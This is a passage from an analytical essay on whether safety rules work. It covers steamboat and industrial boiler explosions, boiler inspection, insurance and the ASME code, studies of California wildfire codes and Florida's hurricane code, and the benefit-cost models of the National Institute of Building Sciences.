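Many people could not believe that ordinary steam pressure did so much damage, and they looked for a more dramatic cause. In 1830 the Franklin Institute, a Philadelphia society for promoting the mechanical arts, formed a committee to investigate the explosions, but could only afford to send out questionnaires.

That February the steamboat *Helen McGregor* had exploded at Memphis, and Congress asked the Treasury Secretary, Samuel Ingham, to report on how to prevent such accidents. Ingham sent two investigators, but steamboat owners refused to help them. He then read about the Institute's committee in a newspaper and offered it money. The scientist Alexander Dallas Bache drew up a list of experiments that would cost about $1,500. Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion* calls this the first federal funding of private research.

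Bache's group built a 14-inch glass boiler, so that they could watch the water, and a three-foot iron one with its own furnace. They also blew up boilers in an abandoned quarry. Their results contradicted several common beliefs.

| Belief | Result |
|---|---|
| Water in a hot boiler splits into hydrogen and oxygen, which then explode | The water did not split |
| Water injected into overheated steam makes the pressure shoot up | The pressure fell, and more water made it fall further |
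| Only a sudden rise in pressure causes an explosion | A slow rise was just as destructive |
| A plug of soft alloy melts at a known temperature and gives a reliable warning | Steam pressure squeezed some of the metals out of the alloy, which made it less reliable |

Bache suggested putting the alloy inside a metal tube, where it would be exposed to the heat but not the pressure. Another group, under the chemist Walter Johnson, built a machine to measure how heat affected the strength of iron and copper. The Franklin Institute published the first part of its findings in 1836 and recommended inspections, minimum standards for equipment and crews, and penalties.

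But the Institute printed only 500 separate copies of the report, and few people who ran steamboats read it. The Patent Office reprinted long extracts in 1849, this time in 10,000 copies, but these did not reach everyone either. Bernhardt quotes a captain who saw the *Knoxville* explode at New Orleans in December 1850. The captain complained that its engineer had refused to buy a pamphlet on explosions that same day, saying that he understood his business. Other engineers presumably turned down the pamphlet too, but people had less reason to remember a refusal when no explosion followed.

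### The steamboat laws of 1838 and 1852

In April 1838 the *Moselle* exploded near Cincinnati and killed about 150 people. Congress passed its first steamboat safety law soon afterwards. The law required owners to have their boilers inspected twice a year but did not specify what inspectors should look for. An inspector's only income from the job was the $5 that the boat's owner paid for each inspection, so a strict inspector risked losing customers. The law also treated an explosion as evidence of negligence unless the owner could show otherwise. Few victims sued, partly because many owners had too little money to pay damages.

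The 1852 law created the Steamboat Inspection Service, and the government paid its inspectors. Once a year an inspector had to fill each boiler with cold water and raise the pressure to one and a half times its working level. A weak boiler would split during this test without exploding, because cold water does not flash into steam. Inspectors could also license engineers and pilots and order repairs. Each boiler needed two safety valves, one of them in a locked case, and a pump that could supply enough water. Philadelphia's city council had received a recommendation for the same two valves in 1817.

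Nobody knows exactly how many people steamboat explosions had killed by then. The usual count comes from the U.S. Patent Office's *Report of the commissioner of patents* of December 1848, which gives 233 explosions, 2,562 deaths and 2,097 injuries for 1816 to 1848. The economist David Denault later counted 2,221 deaths in roughly the same period, while the historian Louis Hunter estimated 3,270. The death tolls of single accidents are uncertain too. US Deadly Events' *1830 — Feb 24, steamboat Helen McGregor boiler explosion* collects estimates of between 30 and 60 deaths. Van Tyne's *Steamboat Accidents, Loss of Life, &c*, a list that Congress received in 1840, gives 33, and the Patent Office gives 60.

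Totals like these cannot show whether boats were becoming more dangerous, because passenger travel on the western rivers grew more than sixtyfold between 1825 and 1860. Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi (1994), in *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux*, divided the explosions and deaths by the distance people travelled. A person-mile is one passenger or crew member travelling one mile. Their yearly figures for the western rivers give these averages:

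| Period | Explosions a year | Deaths a year | Deaths per million person-miles | Chance of dying on a 500-mile trip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1825–1838 | 6.4 | 67 | 0.26 | 1 in 7,600 |
| 1839–1852 | 10.8 | 111 | 0.09 | 1 in 22,000 |
| 1853–1860 | 5.9 | 72 | 0.03 | 1 in 72,000 |

The yearly number of deaths fell only after the 1852 law. The risk per mile fell by about two-thirds after each law, but it had been falling since the 1820s as mechanics improved the machinery. The 78% fall in deaths per mile from 1838 to 1839 doesn't show that the new law worked, because Congress acted after the worst year since 1830, and 1839 was about as dangerous as 1834. An unusually bad period is usually followed by a better one, which is also why Hauer's junction would have improved even with useless signals.

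Langlois and colleagues used a statistical model to allow for the long-term trend, the age of the boats and how crowded they were, and found no detectable effect of the 1838 law. After the 1852 law, explosions per mile were about 65% lower than the model would otherwise predict. Extending the earlier pattern to 1853–1860 gives about 130 explosions, but only 47 occurred. A simpler projection, which continues the average decline between the first two periods in the table, gives about 80. The law may therefore have prevented 35 to 85 explosions and, at about 12 deaths each, saved roughly 400 to 1,000 lives.

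The law's benefit shrank over time. The projected rate was more than four times the actual rate in 1853, but less than twice the actual rate by 1860. The law may therefore have brought forward improvements that would have come later anyway, which still helped the people who travelled in the meantime.

The law's effect is also hard to separate from that of other changes. Glass water gauges, stronger boiler heads and the "doctor pump", which kept supplying water while the boat stood at a landing, all became common just before 1852. But when Langlois and colleagues assumed that the effect began in 1848 or 1850, it was no longer significant, so the timing fits the law better. They suggest that federal research may have done more for safety than federal regulation. This is possible, but their model doesn't measure research, and the risk was falling long before most engineers could have read the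 Franklin Institute's findings.

Parts of the new system did not work. By 1855 the Treasury had put a patented alarm, the Evans safety guard, on hundreds of boats. It relied on a melting alloy and seems to have worked badly. Engineers called the guards "intolerable nuisances", and the programme had collapsed by the early 1860s. Inspectors also struggled to enforce the legal maximum pressure, which Bernhardt gives as 150 psi and Langlois and colleagues as 110. They were content if they could hold boats to 170. This suggests that the pressure tests, the pumps and the licensing of engineers did more for safety than the pressure limit.

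The good results also depend on ending the count in 1860. In April 1865 the *Sultana* exploded near Memphis with more than 2,000 people aboard, although it was legally allowed to carry only 376 passengers. Before the voyage, workmen had riveted a thin patch over a damaged part of its boiler. More than 1,500 people died, over two and a half times as many as in all the explosions on the western rivers from 1853 to 1860. The number of explosions is a better guide to the safety of boilers than the number of deaths, because deaths depend heavily on how many people are nearby.

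### Inspection as part of an insurance policy

Congress did not extend the 1852 law to boilers on land. Private inspection began in Britain, where steam users in Manchester founded an association to inspect one another's boilers after a bad explosion in 1854. In 1859 a British company added insurance to inspection, and the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company brought this combination to the United States in 1866. According to the company, now called HSB, its founders thought insurance would give owners a reason to accept inspection and inspectors a reason to do it well. Hartford had to pay if a boiler it had passed blew up, while inspectors under the 1838 law had lost nothing in such cases.

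Inspection was the company's largest expense. Fitch's *Some Distinctive Features of Steam Boiler Underwriting*, a paper written for American actuaries around 1916, reports that insurers spent about half of their premiums on it. Between 1906 and 1915 inspectors found 1,685,920 defects, of which 184,240 were dangerous. Fitch reports that inspection reduced losses. Premiums had also fallen, from between 1% and 1.5% of the sum insured to less than 1% on average, though competition may explain part of that. The figures do not show how many of the dangerous defects would have led to an explosion, and owners who bought insurance may already have been more careful.

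The company also kept a national count, which recorded 170 explosions, 259 deaths and 555 injuries in 1880, according to Scientific American's *Steam Boilers Are Exploding Everywhere* (March 1881). Sawmills and other woodworking plants had 47 of the explosions, while steamboats, tugs, dredges and dry docks together had only 15. *The True Harnessing of Steam*, a history by the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), reports 159 explosions for that year, more than 2,000 over the following decade, and about 100,000 boilers in service by 1890. Based on the 1890 boiler count, about one boiler in 500 exploded each year. The rate was probably higher in the early 1880s, when there were fewer boilers.

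This lets us estimate whether inspection paid. Fitch describes an early policy that covered two boilers and the surrounding property for $4,000, at a premium of $40 a year. With a one-in-500 chance of each boiler exploding in a year, the expected loss was $16 a year even if an explosion destroyed everything insured. If half the premium went to inspection, as it did later, inspection cost $20 a year. An owner who considered only the insured property would have had little reason to pay for it.

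Including deaths changes whether inspection was worth its cost. Explosions in 1880 killed an average of 1.5 people each, so two boilers would have caused an average of about 0.006 deaths a year. At $10 million per life, that is an expected loss of about $60,000 a year. The inspections would cost about $600 in today's money. Americans were much poorer in 1880 and would have paid less for safety, but even if a life were valued at a tenth of today's figure, inspection would have covered its cost by preventing one explosion in ten. Repairs would have added to the cost. Early insurance policies covered only boilers, machinery and buildings, so neither the owner nor the insurer had to account for workers' deaths.

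### From the Grover factory to the first boiler code

On 20 March 1905 a boiler exploded at the Grover shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts. It shot up through three floors and the roof, the building collapsed, and burning coals and broken gas pipes set fire to the ruins. Fifty-eight people died. The factory had been using an old boiler as a backup while workers maintained a newer one.

An inspector had examined the old boiler three months earlier. *Learning from Ignorance* (Thomson, 2013) reports that the investigation blamed a hidden defect. Inspectors then had no X-rays or ultrasound to look for cracks inside the metal, so more frequent visual inspections might not have helped. Construction rules can reduce this danger by requiring a stronger design before a boiler is built.

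After another explosion at a shoe factory in Lynn, Massachusetts, in December 1906, a five-member Board of Boiler Rules began drawing up state standards in 1907 and published them in 1908. Thomson calls them the strictest boiler laws in the country at the time. ASME set up a committee in 1911 to write a model code that any state could adopt. The first edition, dated 1914, came out in 1915 and had 114 pages, according to ASME. It set limits on working pressure, minimum distances between rows of rivets and minimum capacities for safety valves.

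Some manufacturers objected to the pressure limits, and several railway managers wanted separate rules for locomotives. John C. Parker, a Philadelphia engineer in the boiler business, accused ASME of trying to sabotage his company. States nevertheless adopted the code one after another, and by the early 2000s, 49 of the 50 had put parts of it into law.

### Codes, steel and electricity

Boiler explosions of this kind are now very rare. Thomson puts the American rate at effectively zero by about 1970. Meanwhile, steam pressure rose from at most about 10 atmospheres in the nineteenth century to around 160 in modern power stations. The code is an obvious explanation for the decline, but Thomson also credits better steel, reliable welding, better operation, ways of finding hidden cracks and a better understanding of how metal breaks.

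Better steel was not enough by itself to prevent boiler explosions. Good steel became cheap from about 1860, yet explosions in the United States kept increasing for decades. The number of boilers was also growing, so steel may have made each one safer. But British manufacturers could buy the same steel, and Leveson reports 14 deaths from boiler explosions in Britain in 1905 and 383 in the United States.

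Leveson cites no official statistics for either figure and does not give the number of boilers in either country. Still, the United States had only about twice as many people as Britain, and would have needed 27 times as many boilers for the risk per boiler to be equal. Without the Brockton deaths, the ratio is still 23. Fitch blamed American "hustle" and rapid industrial growth, which may well have contributed. But Britain also had inspection associations from 1855, official inquiries into explosions from 1882 and compulsory examinations of factory boilers from 1901. These measures came before the ASME code, so British experience is better evidence for inspection and inquiry than for a detailed construction code.

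New types of boiler probably helped as well. In a water-tube boiler, much of the water is in narrow tubes surrounded by hot gas. By the earlier formula, a tube 4 inches across carries less than a tenth of the stress of a 42-inch shell of the same thickness, and a burst tube releases less water than a burst shell. Even so, seven water-tube boilers exploded together at a St Louis traction company in 1903.

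Electrification could have reduced explosions without making any boiler safer, because a factory with an electric motor does not need its own steam engine. It also moved steam production into large power stations with full-time staff. Around 1916, Fitch thought that electricity had not yet seriously affected boiler insurance. Electrification therefore can't explain Britain's low death toll in 1905, but it could explain much of the American decline after the First World War.

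Fitch's account of locomotive boilers provides some support for regulation. Explosions had been frequent, and most locomotives had no insurance. After federal regulators took control of locomotive design, construction and inspection, explosions fell noticeably within a few years, before electricity had replaced many steam locomotives. But a year or two of accident figures is weak evidence, and Fitch gives no numbers.

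The effects of the code and the other improvements also depended on each other. Better steel plate made boilers safer sooner if the code required everyone to use it, and a welding rule was useful only once welders could meet it. National totals cannot separate these effects. Because states adopted the code at different dates, a better test would compare explosions per boiler in states that had adopted it with those in states that had not.

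## Comparisons of buildings built before and after a code

Researchers have made a kind of comparison for houses that is missing from the boiler records. In these natural experiments, they find similar buildings in the path of the same fire or storm, some built before a building code took effect and some after, and count how many of each survived.

Comparing homes by age alone can mislead. The 2018 Camp Fire destroyed most of the town of Paradise in northern California. Only 11% of the single-family homes built by 1996 survived, compared with 40% of those built later, according to University of California Agriculture and Natural Resources. But the older homes stood closer together and had more trees overhead, which may explain some of the 29-point gap. Newer roofs have also had less time to wear out, and builders may switch to better materials without a law requiring it.

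The most thorough attempt to get round these problems is *Mandated vs. Voluntary Adaptation to Natural Disasters* (Baylis and Boomhower, 2021), which measured how California's wildfire codes affected the survival of homes. The *Journal of Political Economy* has since published a revised version (Baylis and Boomhower, 2026), whose abstract reports the same two main findings, that the codes help homes survive and also protect neighbouring homes. The abstract gives no figures, so the numbers here come from the 2021 draft and may have changed in revision.

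### From the Oakland fire to the 2008 code

The 1991 Oakland Hills fire killed 25 people and caused $1.5 billion in damage. California responded with a series of laws, mostly about roofs. From 1995, new roofs in regulated areas had to be rated at least Class B in laboratory fire tests, and from 1997 they had to be rated Class A where the hazard was high. A Class A roof must withstand a burning block a foot square for 90 minutes in a strong wind without catching fire. In 1999, the state banned unrated roofing everywhere.

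A stricter code in 2008 covered the rest of the house. New homes in regulated areas now need fire-resistant siding and eaves, fine mesh over vents to keep out embers, windows and doors that resist fire for at least 20 minutes, and decks that don't burn.

The rules were compulsory wherever the state provided the fire service. The state sent towns with their own fire departments maps of the zones it considered most dangerous, and the towns could accept or reject the maps and the building rules that came with them. Of 208 local governments, 151 either accepted or claimed to have equally strong rules already. Researchers could therefore compare homes of the same age that faced different rules in different places.

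### Homes on the same street in the same fire

Baylis and Boomhower collected lists of destroyed homes from fire agencies and county tax assessors. They matched these to tax records for all the single-family homes inside each fire's final boundary, including those that survived. The data cover 55,408 homes in 112 wildfires between 2003 and 2020, in California, Arizona, Colorado, Oregon and Washington. The fires destroyed 39% of the homes. The researchers checked the damage records for 556 homes against aerial photographs and found that 99% were correct.

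The records cover 112 fires, but the Camp Fire and the 2017 Tubbs Fire account for more than half of the destroyed homes, so the evidence is not as varied as it might seem. But they also include the homes that didn't burn.

It also helps that the year of construction comes from tax records rather than inspections after the fire, so it is still available for buildings that burned down. *Explainable GeoAI for urban wildfire structure loss* (Farajpoor and Narimani, 2026) examines the January 2025 fire in the Pacific Palisades district of Los Angeles, where the type of eaves was unknown for 69% of the destroyed buildings but only 0.3% of the undamaged ones. A comparison of eaves based on those inspections would mostly cover buildings that survived.

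To separate the effect of the code from that of the fire, Baylis and Boomhower compared homes on the same street in the same fire. Suppose that a street has ten homes from the 1980s and five from 2010, and that a fire destroys five of the old ones and one of the new ones. The loss rates are 50% and 20%, a difference of 30 percentage points. A street where every home is the same age says almost nothing about the code, however badly it burns. The statistical model pools such differences over all the streets:

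chance of destruction = effect of the street and fire + effect of the construction period + effects of slope and vegetation

The street term accounts for whatever the homes on a street have in common, such as the wind that day or how soon the fire engines arrived. These local conditions matter a great deal. Farajpoor and Narimani built a model to predict which Palisades homes would burn. It ranked a destroyed home above a surviving one 92% of the time when tested on homes scattered among those used to build it, but 75% of the time when tested on separate blocks of the city, because much of what it had learned was specific to particular neighbourhoods.

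With this method, a California home built in 2008 or later was about 16 percentage points less likely to burn down than one built around 1990 that faced the same fire. About 40% of the exposed homes burned, so this is a relative reduction of about 40%. The homes built before and after the codes were similar in size and stood on similar slopes. Neither adding the number of bedrooms and the plot size to the model nor comparing only homes on the same side of the street changed the estimate much.

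### What happened where there was no code

The loss rate was roughly flat for homes built before the early 1990s and began to fall only for those built around the time of the new roofing laws. If a 2008 home had done better simply because it was newer, 1980s homes should also have done better than 1960s homes. Homes built before about 1980 even seem to have done slightly better than those built just before the laws, perhaps because their owners had since replaced the roofs.

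A second check uses places without wildfire codes, including the fire areas in the other four states and the parts of California outside the mapped zones. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more or less likely a home was to burn than a pre-1998 home in a place without a code.

| Year built | Code compulsory | Code recommended | No code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1998 | −2.2 | −3.1 | 0 |
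| 1998–2007 | −11.2 | −12.1 | −3.8 |
| 2008–2016 | −15.9 | −15.9 | −0.6 |

The newest homes did 13.7 percentage points better than the pre-1998 ones where the code was compulsory, but only 0.6 points better where there was no code, so the code itself accounts for 13.1 points. This is a better estimate than the 16 points usually quoted, because it excludes any improvement that would have happened anyway. It is still a cut of about a third. The other four states also had programmes that encouraged owners to protect their homes voluntarily, so the 13.1 points are what a legal requirement achieved beyond advice.

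The weakness of this comparison is that only 281 homes in places without a code were built in 2008 or later, so the margin of error on the 0.6-point estimate for them is about 6.5 points either way. The estimate is precise enough to rule out a gain as large as the one in regulated areas, but not a gain of 5 points.

It is also too small to show which set of rules caused the improvement. Where the code was compulsory, 9 of the 13.7 points had appeared by 1998–2007, which suggests that the roofing laws mattered most. But homes without a code also improved by 3.8 points in that period. Subtracting those points leaves only 5.2 for the roofing laws and makes the 2008 code look more important. The 3.8 points may be due to chance, or partly to the ban on unrated roofs, which applied even in the parts of California without a wildfire code. In Paradise, researchers found no significant difference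 in survival between homes built in the eleven years before the 2008 code and those built in the eleven years after it. The evidence for the total effect is therefore stronger than the evidence for the effect of either reform.

The true effect may be somewhat larger than 13 points, because some of the old homes in the comparison had new fire-resistant roofs and some benefited from having a newer house next door.

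### The house next door

Once a few houses catch fire, they spread it to others. In Paradise, over 73% of the destroyed homes were within 59 feet (18 metres) of another building that burned. In the Palisades fire, Farajpoor and Narimani found that the number of buildings nearby was the best predictor of loss, and that the risk rose steeply above 50 to 60 buildings within 100 metres.

Baylis and Boomhower used maps of building outlines to measure the distance between the walls of neighbouring homes. Having one pre-code home less than 10 metres away raised a home's chance of burning down by 2.0 percentage points, and having two or more raised it by 3.1 points. A neighbouring home built under the codes raised it by only 0.1 points. In the areas with the most accurate distances, the increases from pre-code homes were 2.3 points for one and 3.9 points for two or more. The draft gives the benefit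 of a neighbour's compliance as about 2.5 points (6%) in its introduction and about 2 points in its conclusion.

The effect faded with distance and disappeared at 30 to 40 metres, which supports the explanation that fire spreads from house to house. Old houses 60 metres away did not predict losses, though they should have if old neighbours were merely a sign of a dangerous part of the street. But few homes had a neighbour built under the codes, and the 0.1-point estimate has a margin of error of about 2.5 points either way. For a single neighbour, the data can't rule out that a new house is as dangerous as an old one. The contrast is clearer for homes with two or more neighbours.

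### Where the rules pay

In the draft's benefit-cost calculation, losing a home to fire costs about $978,000. This consists of about $767,000 to rebuild and replace the contents, $62,000 to live elsewhere for two years, and $150,000 to clear the debris. Complying with the code adds about $15,660 to the cost of a new home.

Some owners would have protected their homes without a law. Baylis and Boomhower assume that a third would, so the 13.1 points come from the other two-thirds, and the measures themselves must reduce the risk by 13.1 ÷ 0.67, or about 19.5 points. They assume that the protection lasts 40 years and discount future losses at 5% a year, which makes a saving of $1 every year worth about $18 today. The code then pays for itself if the yearly chance of a fire reaching the home is above

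15,660 ÷ (0.195 × 978,000 × 18) ≈ 0.45%

or about one fire in 220 years. Each close neighbour lowers this threshold, to 0.39% with one and 0.27% with four.

For a home with four close neighbours and a 0.35% chance of fire each year, the protection is worth about $12,000 to the owner and another $8,400 to the neighbours. It costs $15,660, so the owner would be right not to buy it, although the neighbourhood as a whole would gain. This externality is a reason to require the protection by law even if every owner understood the risk perfectly.

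The next table gives the threshold for a home with the average number of close neighbours, 1.2, at different costs.

| Work | Cost | Yearly chance of fire above which it pays |
|---|---|---|
| New home, low estimate | $4,029 | 0.10% |
| New home, main estimate | $15,660 | 0.38% |
| New home, high estimate | $29,429 | 0.71% |
| Full retrofit of an existing home | $62,760 | 1.50% |

For a new home, the answer depends heavily on which cost estimate is right. The study behind the $15,660 found no extra cost overall, because fire-resistant siding is cheaper than the usual kind. Baylis and Boomhower left out that saving, reasoning that owners could choose the cheaper siding without a law. Headwaters Economics' more recent *Building wildfire-resistant homes after disasters will save billions* estimates the extra cost at less than 10% on average.

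The assumption that a third of owners would act anyway is less well supported. It comes from inspections of older homes after fires in 2019 and 2020, and more than half of those records lack information on whether a given feature was fire-resistant. If the incomplete records are mostly of destroyed homes, as they were for eaves in the Palisades, the true share is probably lower. At the extreme, if no owner had acted voluntarily, the measures would cut the risk by only 13.1 points, and the threshold for a home with no close neighbours would rise from 0.45% to 0.68%.

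Correcting other omissions would strengthen the case for the code. The calculation leaves out deaths, distress and the cost of fighting the fires. It also treats a loss of $978,000 as exactly a thousand times as bad as a loss of $978, although many owners are underinsured and the larger loss could ruin them. If insurance covers only a third of the loss and the owner strongly dislikes risk, the threshold for a new home drops from 0.38% to 0.20%.

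The calculation covers the 2008 code as a whole, so it gives the average return on all the rules, not the return on those added in 2008. For a home with a 0.5% chance of fire each year, reducing the risk of destruction by a further 4 percentage points is worth about $3,500, and by 8 points about $7,000. The data don't show whether the 2008 additions reduced the risk by about 4 points or 8, or whether they reduced it at all in Paradise, so it is uncertain whether the additions alone are worth their cost.

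A full retrofit, which replaces the roof and the outside walls, costs four times as much as building to the code and protects the house no better. It pays only where the yearly risk of fire is at least about 1.5%, or one fire every 67 years. Several Californian postcodes have a yearly risk above 2%, but they are exceptions, and even for a badly insured owner who strongly dislikes risk, the threshold falls only to 1.15%. Cheaper partial measures, such as mesh over the vents, might do much better, but Baylis and Boomhower did not measure them separately and leave that to future research.

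This gap matters because so few homes are new. Marketplace's *California's wildfire building codes make newer homes less likely to burn* (2022) quotes the head of the state builders' association, who estimated that about 1 million homes had been built since the 2008 code and that 13.5 to 14 million did not meet it, though many of these are nowhere near a wildfire zone. *Bending the Risk Curve* (2026), the California Senate Insurance Committee's background paper for a hearing, cites a state report that calls for retrofit standards that owners can meet cost-effectively. In 2025, the governor vetoed two bills on protecting homes.

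Comparing homes on one street also misses any effect the code has on the number of homes. Ren (2025), in *Permission to Build*, compared land on either side of the boundaries of California's regulated areas and found significantly less housing development on the regulated side. That could be a further benefit if it keeps people out of the path of fires, or a loss if they would have accepted the risk. Ostriker and Russo apply a similar method to American floodplain rules and count both the reduction in houses on low ground and the higher floors in the houses that people still build there.

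House prices roughly show how much buyers value the protection. *Wildfire risk and home prices* (2026) estimates that homes built under California's codes sell for 1.4% to 2.5% more than older ones, or about $10,000 to $17,500 on a $700,000 home. A basic set of fire protections costs roughly the same.

### Florida's hurricane code

Hurricane Andrew devastated South Florida in 1992 and showed that building practice and enforcement there had been deteriorating for twenty years. Florida responded with a strict statewide code, which came fully into force in 2001. Simmons, Czajkowski and Done published the main study of its effects in 2018. They used insurance records from 2001 to 2010, when seven hurricanes made landfall in the state.

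BRINK's *Building for Disaster*, the researchers' account for general readers, reports that homes built under the code suffered 53% less damage than older homes. Owners of the newer homes were also less likely to file a claim, and the two effects together reduced losses by 72%. If the 53% refers to damage per claim, owners of the newer homes must have filed about 40% fewer claims.

The 72% estimate is less reliable than the California one. Baylis and Boomhower point out that the Florida data are totals for each postcode and decade of construction rather than records of individual homes. The code also applied to the whole state, so there were no new Florida homes without it to use as a comparison. A house built in 2003 had a one-year-old roof when a hurricane hit in 2004, while many older houses had roofs that had been through decades of sun and storms. Some of the 72% probably comes from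 the difference between new and old roofs, and that part will shrink as the new homes age.

The researchers compared the extra cost of building to the code with the wind damage it should prevent over a home's life. The benefit-cost ratio ranged from 2.67 to 7.93, depending on the sample of losses they used. After 2005 no hurricane made landfall in Florida until 2016, so a sample that includes 2004 and 2005 may exaggerate the damage in a typical decade. Even if typical losses were half what the researchers assumed, the lowest ratio would still be about 1.3. The ratios leave out deaths and injuries.

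As in California, some measures do not pay, even though the code does on average. *Building code economic performance under variable wind risk* (2019) looks separately at regions of Florida with stronger and weaker winds. It finds that the code passes a benefit-cost test overall, except where builders use a more expensive way of protecting the house from flying debris.

Baylis and Boomhower describe the results of a 2013 study by Carolyn Dehring and Martin Halek as conflicting with those of Simmons and his colleagues. The study covered several hundred Florida homes in Hurricane Charley, which struck in 2004, and a sample of that size could miss a real effect. If 150 new homes and 150 old ones went through a storm that badly damaged 30% of them, the margin of error on the difference would be about 10 percentage points. The conflict is a reason to trust the exact figure of 72% less, but one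 small sample from one storm does not outweigh ten years of insurance claims from the whole state.

### Enforcement

The Iroquois Theatre violated Chicago's existing rules, and some buildings in Florida also violated existing rules before Hurricane Andrew. Comparisons of old and new homes therefore measure the effect of a code as inspectors enforce it, which may be much smaller than its effect would be if everyone obeyed it.

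The insurance industry grades American communities on how strong their building codes are and how well they enforce them. *Demonstrating the intensive benefit to the local implementation of a statewide building code* (2016) uses these grades to compare places within Florida. The statewide code reduced wind losses by about 72%, and proper local administration and enforcement reduced them by a further 15% to 25%. If that further reduction applies to the remaining losses, for every $100 of damage to an older home, a new home would have $28 of damage in an ordinary community and $21 to $24 in one that enforces the code well.

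That is a useful gain for the cost of some inspectors, but the estimate is open to doubt. Towns chose how strictly to enforce the code, and those that pay for good inspectors may also have richer residents who look after their houses. Even the town with the weakest enforcement had to adopt the statewide code, so the figure does not show what would happen if enforcement stopped altogether.

In California, officials enforce building codes mainly when someone builds a new house. The roofing laws also applied to any owner in a regulated area who replaced more than half of a roof in one year, but officials made little effort to check whether these owners complied.

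### Codes that came after disasters

California wrote its roofing laws after the Oakland fire, and Florida wrote its code after Hurricane Andrew. Australia strengthened its wind rules in the north in 1980, after Cyclone Tracy wrecked Darwin. Moore, Oklahoma, adopted a stricter wind code after a tornado killed 24 people there in 2013. The officials who wrote these codes had seen which parts of a house failed, so the studies measure how much people gained by learning from one disaster before the next. The same governments might well have protected the wrong parts if they had written a code before any disaster, and the studies don't measure what such a code would have achieved.

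The local governments that accepted California's hazard maps came a little closer to foresight, since most of them were responding to a fire in another city. Even so, it was hard to predict where the next fire would cause damage. Headwaters Economics reports that only 60% of the 11,500 single-family homes destroyed around Los Angeles in January 2025 were in areas where the state requires the wildfire code, and owners of the other 40% may rebuild without following it.

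In parts of California where the yearly chance of fire is 1%, protecting a home with the average number of neighbours is worth about $41,600. Meeting the code during construction costs $15,660, a net gain of about $26,000, while a full retrofit would cost about $21,000 more than it saved. If a town with that risk waits for a fire before writing a code, it therefore gives up about $26,000 on every unprotected house built in the meantime, provided it could have known without the fire what the code should require.

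## Benefit-cost models, and reviews of precautions after the fact

Researchers can compare how old and new houses fare only after a disaster, so a government deciding on a building code beforehand needs a model. The best-known American example is the National Institute of Building Sciences' *Natural Hazard Mitigation Saves* (2019), which covers floods, hurricanes, earthquakes and wildfires. Its most quoted result is that adopting current model building codes saves $11 for every dollar it costs.

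Other researchers have reviewed old warnings and regulations to see whether the danger was real and what the precaution actually cost. Their results are a useful check on the models, which depend on forecasts of the danger and the cost.

### How the Institute calculated its ratios

For each measure, the Institute's researchers simulated how often hazards of different strengths would strike. They applied damage functions, which give the share of a building's value lost at, for example, a given depth of water. They added the costs of temporary housing, interrupted business and insurers' overheads to the repair costs, and for some hazards they included a monetary value for deaths, injuries and post-traumatic stress. The measure's benefit is the reduction in this total.

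This table uses invented figures for a house near a river. The house and its contents are worth $260,000, and its floor is at the official flood level, which the river has a 1% chance of exceeding each year.

| Height of flood above the official level | Chance each year | Share of value lost | Share lost if the floor is a foot higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half a foot | 0.6% | 15% | None |
| 2 feet | 0.3% | 30% | 20% |
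| 4 feet | 0.1% | 45% | 38% |

The expected loss is $585 a year with the floor at the flood level and $255 with the floor a foot higher, so the extra foot saves $330 a year. The National Institute of Building Sciences' *Natural Hazard Mitigation Saves* (2018), the edition that covers existing codes, uses a discount rate of 2.2%. At that rate, saving $1 a year for 75 years is worth about $36.60 today, so the extra foot is worth about $12,000. If it costs $2,000, the benefit-cost ratio is 6.

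The National Institute of Building Sciences compared the 2018 model codes with the rules of about 1990, when builders commonly put the lowest floor at the flood level. The 2018 codes require it to be one foot higher. For one year's new buildings, the extra foot costs $90 million and avoids $550 million in future losses. The stricter hurricane rules cost $540 million and avoid $5.6 billion, and the stricter earthquake rules cost $600 million and avoid $7 billion. Together the three cost about $1.2 billion and avoid about $13.2 billion, which gives the benefit-cost ratio of 11 to 1. The Institute estimates that the stricter rules add about 1% to the cost of construction.

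### Diminishing returns in practice

The Institute also estimated the return on building above the code, on private retrofits and on federal grants for protection.

| Hazard | Adopting the 2018 codes | Exceeding the code | Private retrofits | Federal grants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| River flood | 6:1 | 5:1 | 6:1 | 7:1 |
| Hurricane surge | – | 7:1 | – | – |
| Wind | 10:1 | 5:1 | 6:1 | 5:1 |
| Earthquake | 12:1 | 4:1 | 13:1 | 3:1 |
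| Wildfire | – | 4:1 | 2:1 | 3:1 |
| All | 11:1 | 4:1 | 4:1 | 6:1 |

The theory of the optimal margin predicts a fall like the one from 11:1 to 4:1, since a sensible code-writer starts with the measures that save the most per dollar. But the two ratios cover different hazards, and the Institute did not always count the same losses. For example, the first foot above the flood level saves $550 million, while the next four save $4.2 billion, or about $1 billion each. It makes little sense for the savings per foot to rise for the same houses, but they do so partly because the second estimate includes about $1 billion for deaths, injuries and post-traumatic stress, and the first includes nothing for them.

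The ratios for coastal houses can be compared more directly, because the Institute calculated them at several heights with the same method. In Georgia, raising a new house from the required one foot above the flood level to two feet returns $6.70 per dollar spent. Raising it from one foot to six returns an average of $3.80 per dollar. If each foot costs the same, the last four feet return about $3.10 per dollar. Nationally, the ratio falls from 16.9 for the first extra foot to 7 at the greatest height that still pays.

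Despite its lower ratio, exceeding the codes would save another $11.7 billion a year after costs, nearly as much as the roughly $11.9 billion saved by adopting them.

That second gain depends on exceeding the code only where doing so saves more than it costs. For earthquakes, exceeding the code pays in about 400 of the country's roughly 3,100 counties, and the existing code is strict enough for about three-quarters of Americans. Stricter rules for wildfire pay in about 10,000 of the 47,870 census blocks that the Institute examined. The 4:1 ratios leave out the places where the measure would lose money, so a national law that applied everywhere would have a lower ratio.

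Returns vary even more among individual retrofits. Strapping a water heater to the frame of the house to prevent a fire in an earthquake returns $24 per dollar spent, while strapping down a television returns $2. More than half of the $2.2 trillion in savings from retrofits would come from buying houses in floodplains and turning the land into open space, which is not a retrofit in the usual sense.

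### What the ratios depend on

The discount rate of 2.2% is close to the government's cost of borrowing and much lower than the 7% used in federal practice. At 7%, saving $1 a year for 75 years is worth about $14.20 today instead of $36.60. The ratio for the one-foot flood rule would then fall from 6.1 to 2.4, which would still make it a good investment. The rule would break even only at a rate of about 17%. Protecting existing houses against wildfire is more doubtful. With the Institute's higher cost estimate, the ratio is 1.8, and at 7% it would drop to about 0.7, or 0.9 if the houses would last only another 40 years.

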